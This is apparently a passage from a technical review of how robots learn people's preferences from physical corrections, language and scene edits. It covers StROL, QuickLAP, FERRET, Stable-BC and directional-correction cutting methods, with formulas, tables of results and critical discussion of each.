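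In a second study, 12 people corrected a cup that was too high or at the wrong angle. The robot knew the relevant feature in only half the tasks. It used either the ordinary gradient rule or the confidence-weighted one, and participants did not know how either worked. The confidence-weighted rule had lower regret when the robot did not know the feature (p = 0.001), but there was no detectable difference when it did (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the confidence-weighted rule (p = 0.0046), but did not rate it better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

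That is expected, because the method prevents damage but does not supply the missing feature. The person still has to hold the arm where they want it.

A low β̂ can mean that a feature is missing or that the person is clumsy, and the robot responds the same way to both. Random errors in a clumsy person's pushes would average out if the robot learned from enough of them, but the robot reduces each update almost to nothing. The two formulas therefore imply that a very noisy person may teach the robot almost nothing during a task. Someone who can only reach the arm from an awkward angle has the same problem.

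The estimate also depends on how hard the person pushes. If the features change in proportion to force, doubling the force of a push in the same direction quadruples the wasted effort, so β̂ falls to a quarter. A person who pushes hard therefore seems less rational than one who pushes gently at the same angle.

The method can also fail to detect that a feature is missing. In the earlier example, a person presses the cup down because it is passing their face too fast. The push is an efficient way to lower the cup, so β̂ will be high and the robot will learn a preference about height.

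### Using what the person says

People can often say what they are correcting. In the method of Abi Nader, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *QuickLAP*, the person speaks while making a physical correction, and a large language model interprets the words alongside a list of how the correction changed each feature. One call to the model produces a mask r_i, which is 1 if the person was talking about feature i and 0 if not. A second call produces a suggested change μ_i in the weight and a confidence m_i between 0 and 1. The update is

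θ_i(t+1) = θ_i(t) + (σ_i² ΔΦ_i + μ_i) / (Λ_i σ_i² + 1)

Here σ_i² is the variance the method assigns to the suggested change, which is close to zero at full confidence and very large at zero confidence. Λ_i measures how strongly the prior keeps a weight near its current value. It is about 1/α for a feature the person mentioned and very large for the others. The formula gives the θ that maximises the sum of the gradient rule's θ·ΔΦ and the log densities of two normal distributions, one centred on the current estimate and the other on the language model's suggestion.

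Suppose the person says "lower" while making the crooked push, and the language model selects only the table feature and outputs a suggested increase of 0.4 in its weight. With α = 0.5, the weight rises by 0.2 at zero confidence, the same as under the one-at-a-time rule, and by 0.4 at full confidence. If σ² = 1, it rises by 0.27. The mask would still select the table feature if the push had tilted the cup more than lowered it. It can also select two features if the person mentions both.

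Abi Nader and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car whose user cared most about avoiding cones and other cars. They compared it with the gradient rule and with a version that used the mask but not the suggested changes. The table shows the errors after four interventions, averaged over six phrasings. The error is the mean squared difference between the learned and true weights after both are scaled to the same length.

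| Driving scene | Gradient rule | With mask only | QuickLAP | Reduction against gradient rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One cone | 0.692 | 0.478 | 0.207 | 70% |
| Cone and puddle | 0.594 | 0.303 | 0.076 | 87% |
| Three lanes, cone, puddle and car | 0.450 | 0.418 | 0.347 | 23% |
| Four lanes, several of each | 0.319 | 0.288 | 0.206 | 35% |

The paper's headline figure, a reduction of over 70%, therefore holds for only two of the four scenes. In a simulated arm task, the error fell by 56%, from 0.102 to 0.044. Vague words also reduced the error. Averaged over the driving scenes, it was 0.51 for the gradient rule, 0.28 when the simulated user said "Be careful", and 0.17 when the user said "Steer clear of the cone".

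The mask alone made a modest difference in the two busier scenes and hardly any in the arm task, where the error was 0.100. In these tests, knowing which feature the person meant was often less useful than knowing a suggested change to its weight. Some of the benefit of the suggested changes may come from their larger steps. With the settings used for driving, the gradient rule changes a weight by ΔΦ_i, whereas the suggested change can be up to five times as large. A higher learning rate might give the gradient rule part of the same benefit.

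Simulated users said things that corresponded directly to features, and a language-only version, which left the physical correction out of the update, did about as well as the full method, though its language model still received the feature changes. When 15 non-experts taught the simulated car with a steering wheel and their voice, some gave instructions such as "move to the right lane", which matches no single feature. With these participants, the full method had lower error than both the language-only version (p = 0.015) and the gradient rule (p = 0.040). Participants also preferred it to both and found it more understandable and collaborative than the gradient rule, but not significantly easier to use or more predictable.

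One participant said "stay away" while steering towards the obstacle. The researchers report that combining the speech with the steering prevented the usual wrong update, but they did not systematically measure how well the method works when the two contradict each other.

Speech also added a delay of about 3 to 6 seconds per intervention for recording, transcription and the two language-model calls. This is a fifth to two fifths of a fifteen-second carry. The researchers expect faster models to bring the delay below a second.

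The mask relies on people mentioning everything they mean to correct. If someone says "lower" while also deliberately moving the cup away from the laptop, the robot discards the correction about the laptop. Words also cannot make up for an incomplete push. The limit on the suggested change is proportional to ΔΦ_i, so if a push does not change a feature at all, nothing the person says can change its weight.

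### Learning from when the person steps in

A person also chooses when to push. If they let the cup rise for two seconds before pressing it down, they presumably preferred its height at the start to the height it had reached. Wang and Fitzgerald use this idea to compare moments in the robot's motion. They assume that the value V of the robot's behaviour falls at every step until the person intervenes, so that V(x_t) > V(x_{t+1}). An alternative version lets the value rise to a peak first, for a robot that starts well and then goes wrong. They also match the corrected motion with the motion it replaced at 30 points and assume that the corrected one is better at each.

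They trained value functions on these comparisons, using the 876 corrections. They then tested how well the functions identified the goal of a pick-and-place task and predicted how soon the person would intervene. For goals, they measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the inferred distribution and one centred on the true goal, where zero is a perfect match. In the experiments they used to choose their models, comparisons from the correction gave a divergence of 0.073. Comparisons from before the intervention gave 0.159 when they assumed that value fell steadily and 0.239 when they assumed that it peaked first.

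In the final test, combining steady decline with the comparisons from the correction beat a baseline adapted from MILE, an existing method that learns from both the decision to intervene and the correction, on both tasks (p < 0.001). But the combination was not significantly better than the correction alone for inferring the goal. Timing was more useful for predicting interventions. In the model-selection experiments, the average error was 0.94 seconds with the steady-decline comparisons and 1.18 seconds with those from the correction. Timing is therefore informative on its own, but there is little evidence yet that it improves a robot's estimate of what someone wants once the robot has the correction. The tests used recorded data, so they do not show whether a robot that learned this way would need fewer corrections.

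In the results above, V was a neural network. When V was a weighted sum of features, the divergence for goals was 1.57 with comparisons from the correction and 2.10 with steady decline. The features included the legibility of the motion and its progress towards a possible goal, so the result may not carry over to features such as height and distance. Still, it is a reason for caution about learning rules that assume a weighted sum.

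It is a strong assumption that the robot's behaviour gets steadily worse before a correction. A person may be looking at their phone while the arm goes wrong, or the arm may move perfectly until it suddenly swings towards the laptop. In the second case, the robot learns from the comparisons that each good moment was worse than the one before. The peaked version allows for a good start, but it did worse on both tasks. People also differ in how long they wait before correcting the robot, though most of the models performed about as well on people who were not in the training data.

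### Moving the laptop instead of the arm

If a cup stands next to the laptop, dragging the arm away from one also moves it away from the other and makes the path longer. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, propose that the person rearrange the objects instead, while the robot replays the same motion, until that motion is acceptable. Features that depend only on the motion, such as path length, stay the same and cannot explain the change, so the explanation has to involve an object that moved.

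Their method, FERRET, extends the earlier Feature Expansive Reward Learning (FERL), which teaches a robot features that it lacks. In FERL, the person guides the arm from a place where the feature is strong to one where it is weak, for example starting above the laptop and moving away from it, and a neural network learns a quantity that decreases along that path. FERRET also accepts examples in which the laptop moves while the arm's path stays the same. FERRET can teach the robot a missing feature, which the confidence method of Bobu and colleagues cannot do.

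Ngui and colleagues compared FERL with three versions of FERRET. When the laptop stood alone, all four methods could learn to avoid it from movements of the arm. When there was a cup beside the laptop, none could learn from arm movements alone that the laptop was the object to avoid. They learned to avoid the place where the two objects had been, even after the laptop had moved. With examples in which the laptop moved, the *relational* version of FERRET, which describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand, learned roughly the right feature. The other two versions, which use a graph of the whole scene and can represent relations between objects, marked too wide an area as undesirable. FERL did not connect the feature with the laptop at all.

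Ngui and colleagues also tested a preference for avoiding the laptop only when the arm is carrying an open cup. They taught this with arm movements and added closed-cup examples in which the feature was supposed to stay constant. FERL's input didn't include whether the cup was open, so it learned the same feature for both cups. The graph versions had almost no error for the closed cup.

The researchers made all the examples themselves, so the experiments do not show whether ordinary people would edit a scene in a way that helps the robot. The method also learns the feature but not its weight. Someone has to rearrange the table while the robot replays its motion, which is impractical when the robot is partway through carrying an object.

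An edit can also mislead the robot. Suppose someone moves the laptop because it is too close to an open cup, and they don't mind where the arm goes. The move also takes the laptop further from the arm's path. The relational version uses only the relations between objects and the robot's hand, so it would treat the edit as a preference about the arm and ignore the cup.

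## Can a learning rule be redesigned to tolerate imperfect people?

Instead of writing a filter by hand, a designer can simulate imperfect people and train the learning rule on them. Mehta and colleagues do this with StROL (Stabilized and Robust Online Learning), which keeps the designer's rule g and adds a correction ĝ from a neural network:

θ(t+1) = θ(t) + α (g + ĝ)

The five-layer network takes the same inputs as g: the state, the person's action, the robot's action and the current estimate. All its training happens before the robot interacts with anyone.

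### Training on simulated people

The designer has to supply a prior over what people are likely to want and a model of how they make mistakes. Each round of training then has four steps:

1. Draw a state, a current estimate θ and a true preference θ*, taking θ* from the prior.
2. Find the push that would bring the estimate closest to θ* under the original rule g.
3. Add a random error to that push. The mean of the error is the simulated person's bias, and its spread is their noise.
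4. After collecting many such pushes, adjust the network to reduce the sum of α²‖g̃‖² − 2α(e·g̃), where g̃ = g + ĝ and e = θ* − θ.

The expression in step 4 is the left-hand side of the stability condition, so the sum is the total change in squared error over all the simulated pushes. Mehta and colleagues say that training brings as many pushes as possible into the stable input set. However, the sum measures how much the pushes help rather than how many help, so one large improvement can outweigh several small losses.

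Completing the square shows that, for a given push, the sum is smallest when the new estimate is the average of all the values of θ* that could have led to that push, weighted by their probability. This is the mean of the belief that Bayes' rule would give under the same prior and model of mistakes. A perfectly trained network with no limit on its output would therefore output this mean directly, and the robot would not have to do the slow Bayesian calculation during use. The estimate would still depend on the prior and the model of mistakes.

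The simulated person in step 2 knows the robot's learning rule and its current estimate, and chooses the push that will teach it the most. A real person can see neither, and probably pushes the cup to where they want it. In the released code for one of the simulations, the people in the tests act more like this. They choose the best action for their own reward, and the program then adds noise and bias.

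### Why the correction can be no larger than the original step

Mehta and colleagues limit the network's output so that ‖ĝ‖ ≤ ‖g‖, to keep the correction from overpowering the designer's rule. If there is no push and g is zero, the correction is also zero and the estimate doesn't change.

Within this limit, the correction can still change a step a great deal. If ĝ is as long as g and points straight at θ*, their sum points halfway between the two. A push that would have sent the estimate 100 degrees off course then sends it only 50 degrees off, so a short enough step brings the estimate closer to θ*, which no step at 100 degrees could do. The correction can make any push helpful unless the push points directly away from θ*, in which case the correction can at best cancel it. During an interaction, though, the network has no access to θ* and can only direct the correction toward preferences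 that are likely under the prior.

Mehta and colleagues illustrate the effect with a robot carrying a cup near a laptop. A single parameter is −1 if the person wants to avoid the laptop and +1 if they want the cup to go straight to its goal. Under the original rule, the estimate changes gradually with the direction of the push, and similar pushes can lead to different estimates. After training, pushes in one region all move the estimate towards −1, and pushes in the opposite region all move it towards +1. A person can now be quite inaccurate and still convey either preference, but a preference in between becomes harder to convey.

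### Two simulations

In the driving simulation, a robot car is in front of a human driver in the left lane of a two-lane highway. The driver plans either to change lanes and overtake or to follow until the robot changes lanes. The robot estimates how much the driver cares about the distance between the cars, the robot's speed and the driver's heading. Mehta and colleagues simulated 250 drivers and measured the distance between θ and θ*.

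In the other simulation, a seven-jointed arm must learn whether to reach for a plate and avoid a cup, or the reverse. The simulated person corrects it at each of the first five timesteps. Here the researchers measured regret over 100 people.

They compared StROL with the plain gradient rule, the one-at-a-time rule and the confidence-based rule of Bobu and colleagues, which learns little from pushes that its features cannot explain. An end-to-end version of StROL dropped g and left the network to learn the whole rule. The training people had no bias, and their noise was 10% of the largest possible action in the driving task and 25% in the arm task. VT-Collab, the group's code repository, lists the average results, where lower is better:

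| Simulated people | Gradient | One-at-a-time | Confidence-based | End-to-end | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Driving (error)** | | | | | |
| As in training | 0.59 | 0.51 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.31 |
| No noise or bias | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 50% noise, 50% bias | 1.18 | 1.18 | 1.08 | 1.18 | 1.09 |
| Uniform preferences | 1.07 | 1.10 | 1.01 | 0.98 | 0.10 (probably a misprint) |
| **Arm (regret)** | | | | | |
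| As in training | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 3.69 | 0.001 |
| No noise or bias | 0.10 | 0.14 | 0.06 | 3.86 | 0.01 |
| 50% noise, 50% bias | 0.77 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 3.25 | 0.16 |
| Uniform preferences | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 1.12 | 0.12 |

When people behaved as in training, StROL did significantly better than every other rule in both tasks. But in the driving task, little of this advantage came from tolerating mistakes. The gradient rule had an error of 0.55 even with drivers who made no mistakes, and StROL reduced that error by about as much as it reduced the error with noisy drivers. The benefit must have come mainly from the prior given to the network, which included only two kinds of driver.

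Every method started from the prior's mean, but the baselines made no other use of the prior. A fairer comparison would include a method that applies Bayes' rule directly to the two candidate preferences. This takes little computation with StROL's model of mistakes, because the probability of a push under each candidate is a normal density centred on the best push for that candidate. Mehta and colleagues did not test such a method, so the simulations do not show whether the neural network adds anything to the information it was trained on.

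The end-to-end rule was second best in the driving task and by far the worst in the arm task. Mehta and colleagues suggest that a lane change alone is enough to infer what a driver wants, whereas the meaning of a push depends on where the arm is, and the designer's rule already includes this dependence. The network for the arm task was trained for only 500 rounds, about ten minutes without a graphics processor, so more training might have narrowed the gap.

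### More noise, added bias and unexpected preferences

With 50% noise and 50% bias, StROL lost its advantage in the driving task, where it did not differ significantly from the gradient rule (p = 0.051), the confidence-based rule (p = 0.98) or the end-to-end rule (p = 0.80). It still had the lowest regret in the arm task.

StROL's regret in the arm test was uneven across people, which the average does not show. The repository gives the regret as 0.16 ± 0.83. If the second number is a standard deviation, most people must have had a regret near zero and a few a very large one, because regret cannot be negative. For example, four people with a regret of 4 and 96 with none would produce nearly the same figures. A robot that moves quickly towards one of two expected preferences would be likely to produce this pattern, since it will occasionally pick the wrong one and reach for the cup instead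 of the plate.

In another test, the researchers drew people's preferences from a uniform distribution, although they had trained the network to expect two likely preferences. In the arm task, StROL's regret of 0.12 was not significantly different from that of the gradient (p = 0.40), one-at-a-time (p = 0.30) or confidence-based rule (p = 0.31). In the driving task, the repository lists an error of 0.10 for StROL, but the paper reports no advantage, so the true figure is probably close to 1. On average, the wrong prior removed StROL's benefit without making it worse than the alternatives. People whose preferences were close to the expected ones may still have had better results, while the rest had worse ones.

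The researchers also trained the network without an informative prior, drawing preferences from a uniform distribution and giving the simulated people a constant bias of 25% of the largest action. They then tested it on people with a constant bias plus 25% noise. StROL had lower regret than every baseline. The network can learn to subtract a bias the designer knows about, so the result shows that StROL can work without a good prior if the designer knows how people tend to err.

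Mehta and colleagues conclude from these tests that StROL needs either an accurate prior or an accurate human model, but not both. The arm simulations support this, but in the driving simulation an accurate prior did not preserve StROL's advantage when noise and bias were high.

In the last test, simulated people changed their minds, correcting the arm towards one of the two expected preferences for the first two timesteps and towards the other for the remaining three. VT-Collab reports that people conveyed their preferences more efficiently with StROL than with the baselines, but shows the results only as a plot. The training procedure may explain this. If it draws the current estimate independently of θ*, the estimate carries no information about what the person wants, so training doesn't teach the network to retain what it learned from earlier corrections. That makes switching easy, but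 the network would not accumulate evidence as a Bayesian learner does. The test was also favourable to StROL because the new preference was in the prior and most of the corrections were towards it.

### Twelve people and a real arm

Mehta and colleagues then asked 12 people from Virginia Tech to correct a real seven-jointed arm as it carried a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. Each person taught three tasks with each of three learning rules:

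- carry the cup to the plate, low over the table and away from the pitcher
- do the same, and hold the cup upright
- move away from the plate, the pitcher and the table, and hold the cup upright

The robot began each trial with random weights and no memory of earlier trials. The network had trained on simulated people with 25% noise and no bias, whose preferences clustered around three or four likely ones. These included the preferences for the first two tasks but not the third.

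| Average over the three tasks | One-at-a-time | Confidence-based | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Time spent correcting (seconds) | 2.50 | 2.22 | 1.38 |

StROL's regret was 57% lower than that of the confidence-based rule, and people spent 38% less time correcting the robot (p < 0.05 for both). Some people using the other two rules corrected the arm for a long time without much effect, and others gave up after a few pushes. Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive to teach and better at learning the task. Judging by the degrees of freedom, the analysis of the ratings treated the 36 combinations of person and task as independent, which exaggerates the significance of the differences in ratings. The analysis of regret and correction time apparently did not make this assumption.

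These improvements are large for a network that had never trained on a real person's pushes. But much of the improvement may come from the prior, because the researchers wrote the prior and then assigned the tasks. In two of the three tasks, people taught a preference that the network had trained on. They also knew exactly what to aim for, because the robot had played the ideal motion beforehand. People with their own ideas of how to carry a cup will seldom match a designer's list of preferences so closely.

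The third task is the best test of a preference outside the prior, but Mehta and colleagues report averages over all three tasks, with no separate comparison for the third. However, they say regret was consistently lower with StROL across participants and tasks. The study also had no plain-gradient condition. StROL adds its correction to the gradient rule, so without that condition the study cannot separate the effect of the correction from the effect of updating all the weights at once. The one-at-a-time rule is at a disadvantage when a random start leaves several weights wrong.

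The repository contains one trained network for the first task, which has three features, and another for the other two tasks, which have four. Adding a feature therefore requires training again, which took about 45 minutes for the user study. A designer can do this between jobs, but it is too slow for someone who wants to teach the robot a new feature during a carry.

### Tolerating mistakes at the expense of unusual people

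The crooked push in the running example changed the features by (0.4, 0.2). It might have come from a clumsy person with true weights of (0.5, 0), or from a precise person with true weights of (0.2, 0.1), who likes the cup fairly low and slightly closer. With α = 0.5 and a starting estimate of (0, 0), the plain rule would move the estimate to (0.2, 0.1), which matches the precise person's true weights.

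Suppose the designer expects everyone to have weights of (0.5, 0), and the network has learned to move the estimate as close to those weights as its limit allows. Before the push, the estimate is 0.50 from the clumsy person's true weights and 0.22 from the precise person's. The table shows the distances afterwards. For the second push, the precise person again pushes so that the plain rule would reach their weights exactly.

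| Largest correction allowed | Clumsy person, one push | Precise person, one push | Precise person, two pushes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.32 | 0 | 0 |
| Half as long as g | 0.20 | 0.11 | 0.06 |
| As long as g | 0.09 | 0.22 | 0.22 |

A stronger correction helps the clumsy person and hurts the precise one. With the correction at full strength, the precise person's first push leaves the estimate as far from their weights as before. The correction cancels their second push completely and would cancel every later one. Mehta and colleagues' limit stops the correction from being longer than g, but a correction as long as g can still cancel it. If the correction could be only half as long as g, each push by the precise person would at least halve the remaining error. The example is a worst case, because the prior contains only one preference and the network follows it perfectly.

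Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that too strong a correction prevents people from teaching preferences outside the regions that training has favoured, while too weak a correction has little effect. The designer therefore has to tune the correction's weight, and they recommend a lower one when the prior or the human model is unreliable. In the repository, they vary the weight from 0 to 10, both for people who match the training and for people whose preferences do not follow the prior.

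They also suggest that the robot could set the weight itself, using Bayesian inference during the interaction to estimate how close to optimal the person's actions are. It would then rely more on g for a skilled teacher and more on ĝ for a clumsy one. They have not tested this, and it has the same weakness as the confidence-based rule, because judging how good someone's actions are requires some estimate of what they want. If the robot considers only the preferences in its prior, it will mistake a precise person with an unusual preference for a clumsy one and strengthen the correction, which harms that person. To avoid this, the robot would need to consider a much wider range of preferences when judging skill than it used in training.

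### From reward weights to policies

Losey describes StROL as part of a wider approach he calls *learning as control*, which his group has also applied to errors in the robot's state. *Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) uses the approach for *behaviour cloning*, in which a robot learns a policy by copying a person's actions, without inferring a reward.

A cloned policy matches the demonstrations at the states they contain, but a small error takes the robot to a state that nobody demonstrated, where it may make a larger error. Suppose an arm has learned to carry a cup along a straight path and drifts 3 cm to one side. If the policy moves the arm further out at 0.5 cm per second for each centimetre of deviation, the cup will be about 8 cm off after two seconds. If it moves the arm back at the same rate, the deviation will be about 1 cm. Both policies copy the demonstrations perfectly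 on the path, so the usual training loss is the same for both.

Stable-BC adds a penalty that can. It approximates the growth of a small deviation z near each demonstrated state by ż = Az, where the matrix A depends on the policy and on how the robot and its surroundings move. Deviations shrink if every eigenvalue of A has a negative real part, so the training loss penalises positive ones. (This is a local test. A changes as the robot moves, and passing the test at every demonstrated state does not guarantee that deviations shrink along the whole path.)

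If the robot has no model of its surroundings, it can compute only the part of A that describes its own motion. The method then also penalises the policy for reacting strongly to changes in the surroundings. If either penalty is too strong, the robot is stable but useless, because it stops partway through a task or ignores the object it should hit. The designer again has to choose a weight, this time to balance stability against copying the person.

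The researchers tested this version on air hockey. Ten people each controlled a robot arm for about two and a half minutes, hitting a puck against the far side of the table. With 15, 60 or 120 seconds of one person's data, Stable-BC made more consecutive hits than ordinary behaviour cloning (p < 0.05). With 120 seconds, it did almost as well as with 1,200 seconds pooled from all ten people. Ordinary cloning caught up when it had the pooled data, so Stable-BC's advantage is that it needs less data.

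Stable-BC needs no prior over preferences, because the demonstrated states, unlike θ*, are known during training. StROL tries to correct for the person's errors, but Stable-BC treats the demonstrations as correct and makes the robot robust to its own errors. If a person consistently carries the cup too close to their body, Stable-BC will make the robot return to that path more reliably.

Shen, Peng and Huang (2025), in *Denoising-based Contractive Imitation Learning*, object that Stable-BC needs an accurate model of the dynamics and that the matrix A becomes intractable to compute when the state has many dimensions. They instead train one network to predict the next state and another to remove artificial noise. The second network pulls the prediction back towards the demonstrations and chooses an action. This method avoids computing A, but Shen, Peng and Huang do not guarantee that deviations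 always shrink. It reduced sensitivity to disturbances most when the training noise had a standard deviation of about 0.1, and more noise weakened the effect.

### Evidence from outside the group

Recent papers on corrections have not independently tested StROL. Ngui and colleagues only cite it as an improvement in online learning, and Wang and Fitzgerald do not use it as a baseline. All the evidence that StROL works with real people still appears to come from the 12 participants in the original study.

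StROL's weakest assumption is how it simulates people. Its simulated people aim for the most informative push and miss by a random amount, and in the arm simulation they do so at each of the first five timesteps. *Q-OIL* (2026), a later paper, reports that real users step in when the robot's progress stalls, and that their corrections are suboptimal and can diverge from what the robot is learning to do. It also argues that common synthetic models of people have too little basis in how people behave.

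Its own learning method does not require a model of human error. The robot receives a bonus reward for following an intervention, and the bonus matters less as people intervene less often, until the task's original reward dominates again. This limits the long-run damage from bad corrections. The method works when a designer can specify success in advance, as in picking up an object. But when a person wants a cup carried low, the robot has no original reward to return to, because it is still trying to learn that person's preference. Designers could still use such data in StROL by replacing its random errors with recorded ones, since Mehta and colleagues' training procedure accepts any model of how people push.

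## What can be guaranteed if only the direction of a correction is trusted?

StROL works only as well as the designer's model of how people make mistakes. *Learning from Human Directional Corrections* (Jin, Murphey and colleagues, 2020) makes a much weaker assumption, that a correction points towards an improvement. Its method ignores the correction's size.

The size of a correction is harder for a person to get right than its direction. Suppose the cup is 6 cm too high, and being too low is as bad as being too high. Any downward push of less than 12 cm then improves the robot's path. If the cup is only 1 cm too high, the push has to be less than 2 cm. The right direction is down in both cases. As long as the robot's path is not already the best one, half of all possible inputs point towards improvement, however close to the best it is.

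### How a push rules out reward weights

Let u_k be the robot's planned sequence of inputs, such as joint torques, and let a be the person's correction, with zeros at every moment when they did not push. Written for rewards instead of the paper's costs, the assumption is

∇R(u_k; θ*) · a > 0

with the gradient taken over the inputs. In other words, the true reward starts to rise as the inputs move in the direction of a. The reward is a weighted sum of features plus a known term, such as reaching the goal, which fixes the scale. The inequality is therefore linear in the weights:

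h·θ* + b > 0

Here h_i is the rate at which feature i changes as the inputs move along a, and b is the same rate for the known term. The robot can compute both from its plan, the push and a differentiable model of its own dynamics. That model also gives the effect of a push at one moment on the rest of the motion, so the robot needs no separate rule for spreading the push along the path.

The robot chose u_k as the best plan for its current guess θ_k. At a best plan, no small change in the inputs raises the reward, so h·θ_k + b = 0. Subtracting this from the inequality gives

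h·(θ* − θ_k) > 0

So θ* lies on one side of a plane through the current guess, and the robot can discard every candidate on the other side. Doubling the push doubles h but doesn't move the plane. For small pushes, h is also the feature change that the gradient rule uses as its step, and the inequality is the condition for a short enough step to bring the estimate closer to θ*. Unlike the cutting method, the gradient rule requires a choice of step length.

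Jin and colleagues allow for noise by having the robot average several corrections to the same plan before it rules out any reward parameters, so only the average has to point in the right direction.

### Why the next guess comes from the centre

Each cut passes through the robot's current guess, at an angle set by the direction of the person's push. If the guess is near the centre of the candidate set, a cut at any angle removes a sizeable part of the set, whereas a cut through a guess near the edge may remove very little. Jin and colleagues use the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits inside the set as the guess, which a convex optimiser can find quickly.

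In the running example, the true weights on closeness to the table and closeness to the person are (0.5, 0). Suppose the robot knows only that both weights lie between −2 and 2, so the possible weights form a square of area 16. The person presses the cup down and accidentally pulls it half as far towards themselves. Using its next guess, the robot carries the cup too low, so the person lifts it and again accidentally pulls it closer.

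| Guess | Feature change, h | What the robot learns | Area left |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | (2, 1) | 2θ₁ + θ₂ > 0 | 8 |
| (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | 2θ₁ − θ₂ < 2 | 4.5 |

Both pushes were crooked, but θ* satisfies both inequalities, so it is still a candidate. The remaining set is a triangle with its centre at (0.5, 1), so the estimate of the first weight is now right and that of the second is much too high. The accidental pulls counted as evidence, and the person will have to push the cup away to undo their effect.

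### What the convergence theorem promises

The theorem has three assumptions: θ* lies in the starting box, every averaged correction points towards improvement, and the robot's plan is at least locally optimal for its guess. Under these assumptions, the cuts never remove θ*. Jin and colleagues also state that, with r weights, each cut leaves at most 1 − 1/r of the volume. If the box allows weights up to R in size, the volume falls to (2ε)^r within

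K = r log(R/ε) / −log(1 − 1/r)

corrections. At this rate, shrinking the set to 1% of its original volume takes 7 corrections with two weights, 12 with three, 21 with five and 30 with seven.

The rate cannot be right in general, though. The formula allows at most 50% of the area to remain after a cut, but the second cut in the example left 56%. With a single weight, the formula gives zero, but a cut through the middle of an interval leaves half of it. The volume still shrinks exponentially, because each cut removes at least half of the ellipsoid, and the ellipsoid, enlarged r times about its centre, covers the whole set. A cut therefore removes at least 1/(2r^r) of the volume, or an eighth with two weights. At that rate, the volume is guaranteed to fall to 1% only after 35 corrections, although most cuts remove far more. If the robot used the set's centre of gravity as its guess, each cut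 would leave at most 63% of the volume, whatever the number of weights, and 11 corrections would guarantee 1%. Jin and colleagues mention this option but note that the centre of gravity takes more computation to find.

The volume of the candidate set can also shrink to zero without the guess approaching θ*. If the person sits where lowering the cup always brings it closer to them by the same amount, all the cuts are parallel and the candidates shrink to the line θ₁ + θ₂ = 0.5. The guess then settles near (0.25, 0.25), as it does under the gradient rule, so the cutting method also needs varied corrections.

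### Two games and a quadrotor

In a simulated pendulum task, Jin and colleagues compared their cutting method with the gradient rule at three sizes of correction. With the largest corrections, the gradient rule nearly converged, but its regret rose sharply after about 30 corrections. With the smallest, about a third smaller than the largest, it was stable but slow. The cutting method found θ* at all three sizes.

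Seventeen volunteers from Purdue University's engineering college then played two simulated games with a keyboard. In one, players taught a two-jointed arm with five unknown weights to reach a target without hitting an obstacle. In the other, they taught a quadrotor with seven unknown weights to fly through a gate and land. The robots were not given the position of the obstacle or the gate. Each person played five rounds of each game with each method, without knowing which method was in use. For the gradient rule, the size of a correction depended on how long the player held the key. A round failed if the robot had not succeeded after 20 corrections in the arm game or 15 in the quadrotor game.

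| | Cutting method | Gradient rule |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, successful rounds | 97.65% | 80.00% |
| Arm, corrections per successful round | 3.66 | 11.21 |
| Quadrotor, successful rounds | 94% | 82% |
| Quadrotor, corrections per successful round | 3.27 | 12.20 |

All four differences were significant. With the cutting method, nobody lost any rounds while getting used to the game. With the gradient rule, players lost an average of 0.82 rounds in the arm game (p = 0.02) and 0.24 in the quadrotor game, where the difference was not significant (p = 0.09).

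In one player's quadrotor round, two presses of "up" moved a weight that governs height from 0 to −3.99, halfway to the edge of its range. The quadrotor then flew too high, the player pressed "down", and the weight went back to −1.89. The method learns quickly because of these big jumps, which come from the starting box. A higher learning rate might have helped the gradient rule close part of the gap. Holding down a key is also an awkward way to show how large a correction should be, and people might do better pushing a real robot arm by hand.

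Success in these games meant getting past the obstacle, which many different weights achieve, so three or four corrections could be enough even with seven unknown weights. Similarly, in the pendulum simulations, the robot's motion converged after about 10 corrections, before its weights, which took about 20.

One novice who had practised in the game also taught a real Parrot Mambo quadrotor. The first flight missed the gate on the right, the second was too low, and the third was heading for the left pillar when an emergency stop ended it. The novice had corrected all three, the third just before the stop, and the fourth flight went through the gate and landed on target. This was a single run. In all of these experiments, the robot restarted the task after each update. Jin and colleagues describe a version that replans from wherever the robot is, which a fifteen-second carry would require,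 but they did not test it.

### Learning a safety limit

*Safe MPC Alignment with Human Directional Feedback* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses directional corrections to learn a safety constraint. In model predictive control (MPC), a robot repeatedly plans a short way ahead and carries out only the first step of each plan. Here the robot already knows the cost J of its task and has to learn a constraint g(ξ; θ) ≤ 0, such as how near the cup may come to the laptop. The function g is again a weighted sum of features, with one weight fixed.

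The robot plans with the combined cost J − γ ln(−g), whose second term grows without limit as a plan approaches the boundary. Xie and colleagues assume that a correction points towards a lower combined cost under the person's own constraint, and that the person makes it while the robot is still safe. Each assumption gives a linear inequality on θ, so every correction cuts the set of possible θ twice. They call this *hypothesis space cutting*. The method relies on people correcting the robot early. If someone pushes only once the cup is over the laptop, the robot infers that this position was safe and discards the true constraint.

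People usually accept a range of constraints, so the theorem assumes that the acceptable weights include at least a small ball. Correct cuts never remove any of the ball, so the candidate set cannot become smaller than it. The robot must therefore reach an acceptable constraint after a finite number of corrections. The paper calculates a bound on that number from the same 1 − 1/r rate, so the bound is not a strict guarantee either. For a pendulum with two unknown weights, the bound was 17 corrections, and all ten simulated runs stayed within it.

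The method can also detect that the starting box contains no acceptable weights, because the candidates then shrink onto the edge of the box. If they shrank to a point in its interior instead, every cut would have kept both that point and the ball of acceptable weights, which lies outside the box. Each cut keeps a convex region, so it would also have kept everything between the two. Part of that space is inside the box and has volume, so the candidates could not have shrunk to a point. After the maximum number of corrections, the robot therefore checks whether any weight is almost at its limit. When Xie and colleagues gave the pendulum a box that was too small, the guess drifted to the edge and the algorithm stopped after seven corrections.

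This test can raise a false alarm if a person's true weight is near the limit. It may also miss an absent feature, because the proof assumes that some weights, inside the box or outside it, fit all the corrections. If none do, the robot gets no clear signal, because every cut passes through the middle of the remaining set and always leaves some candidates, even when the person's corrections contradict one another.

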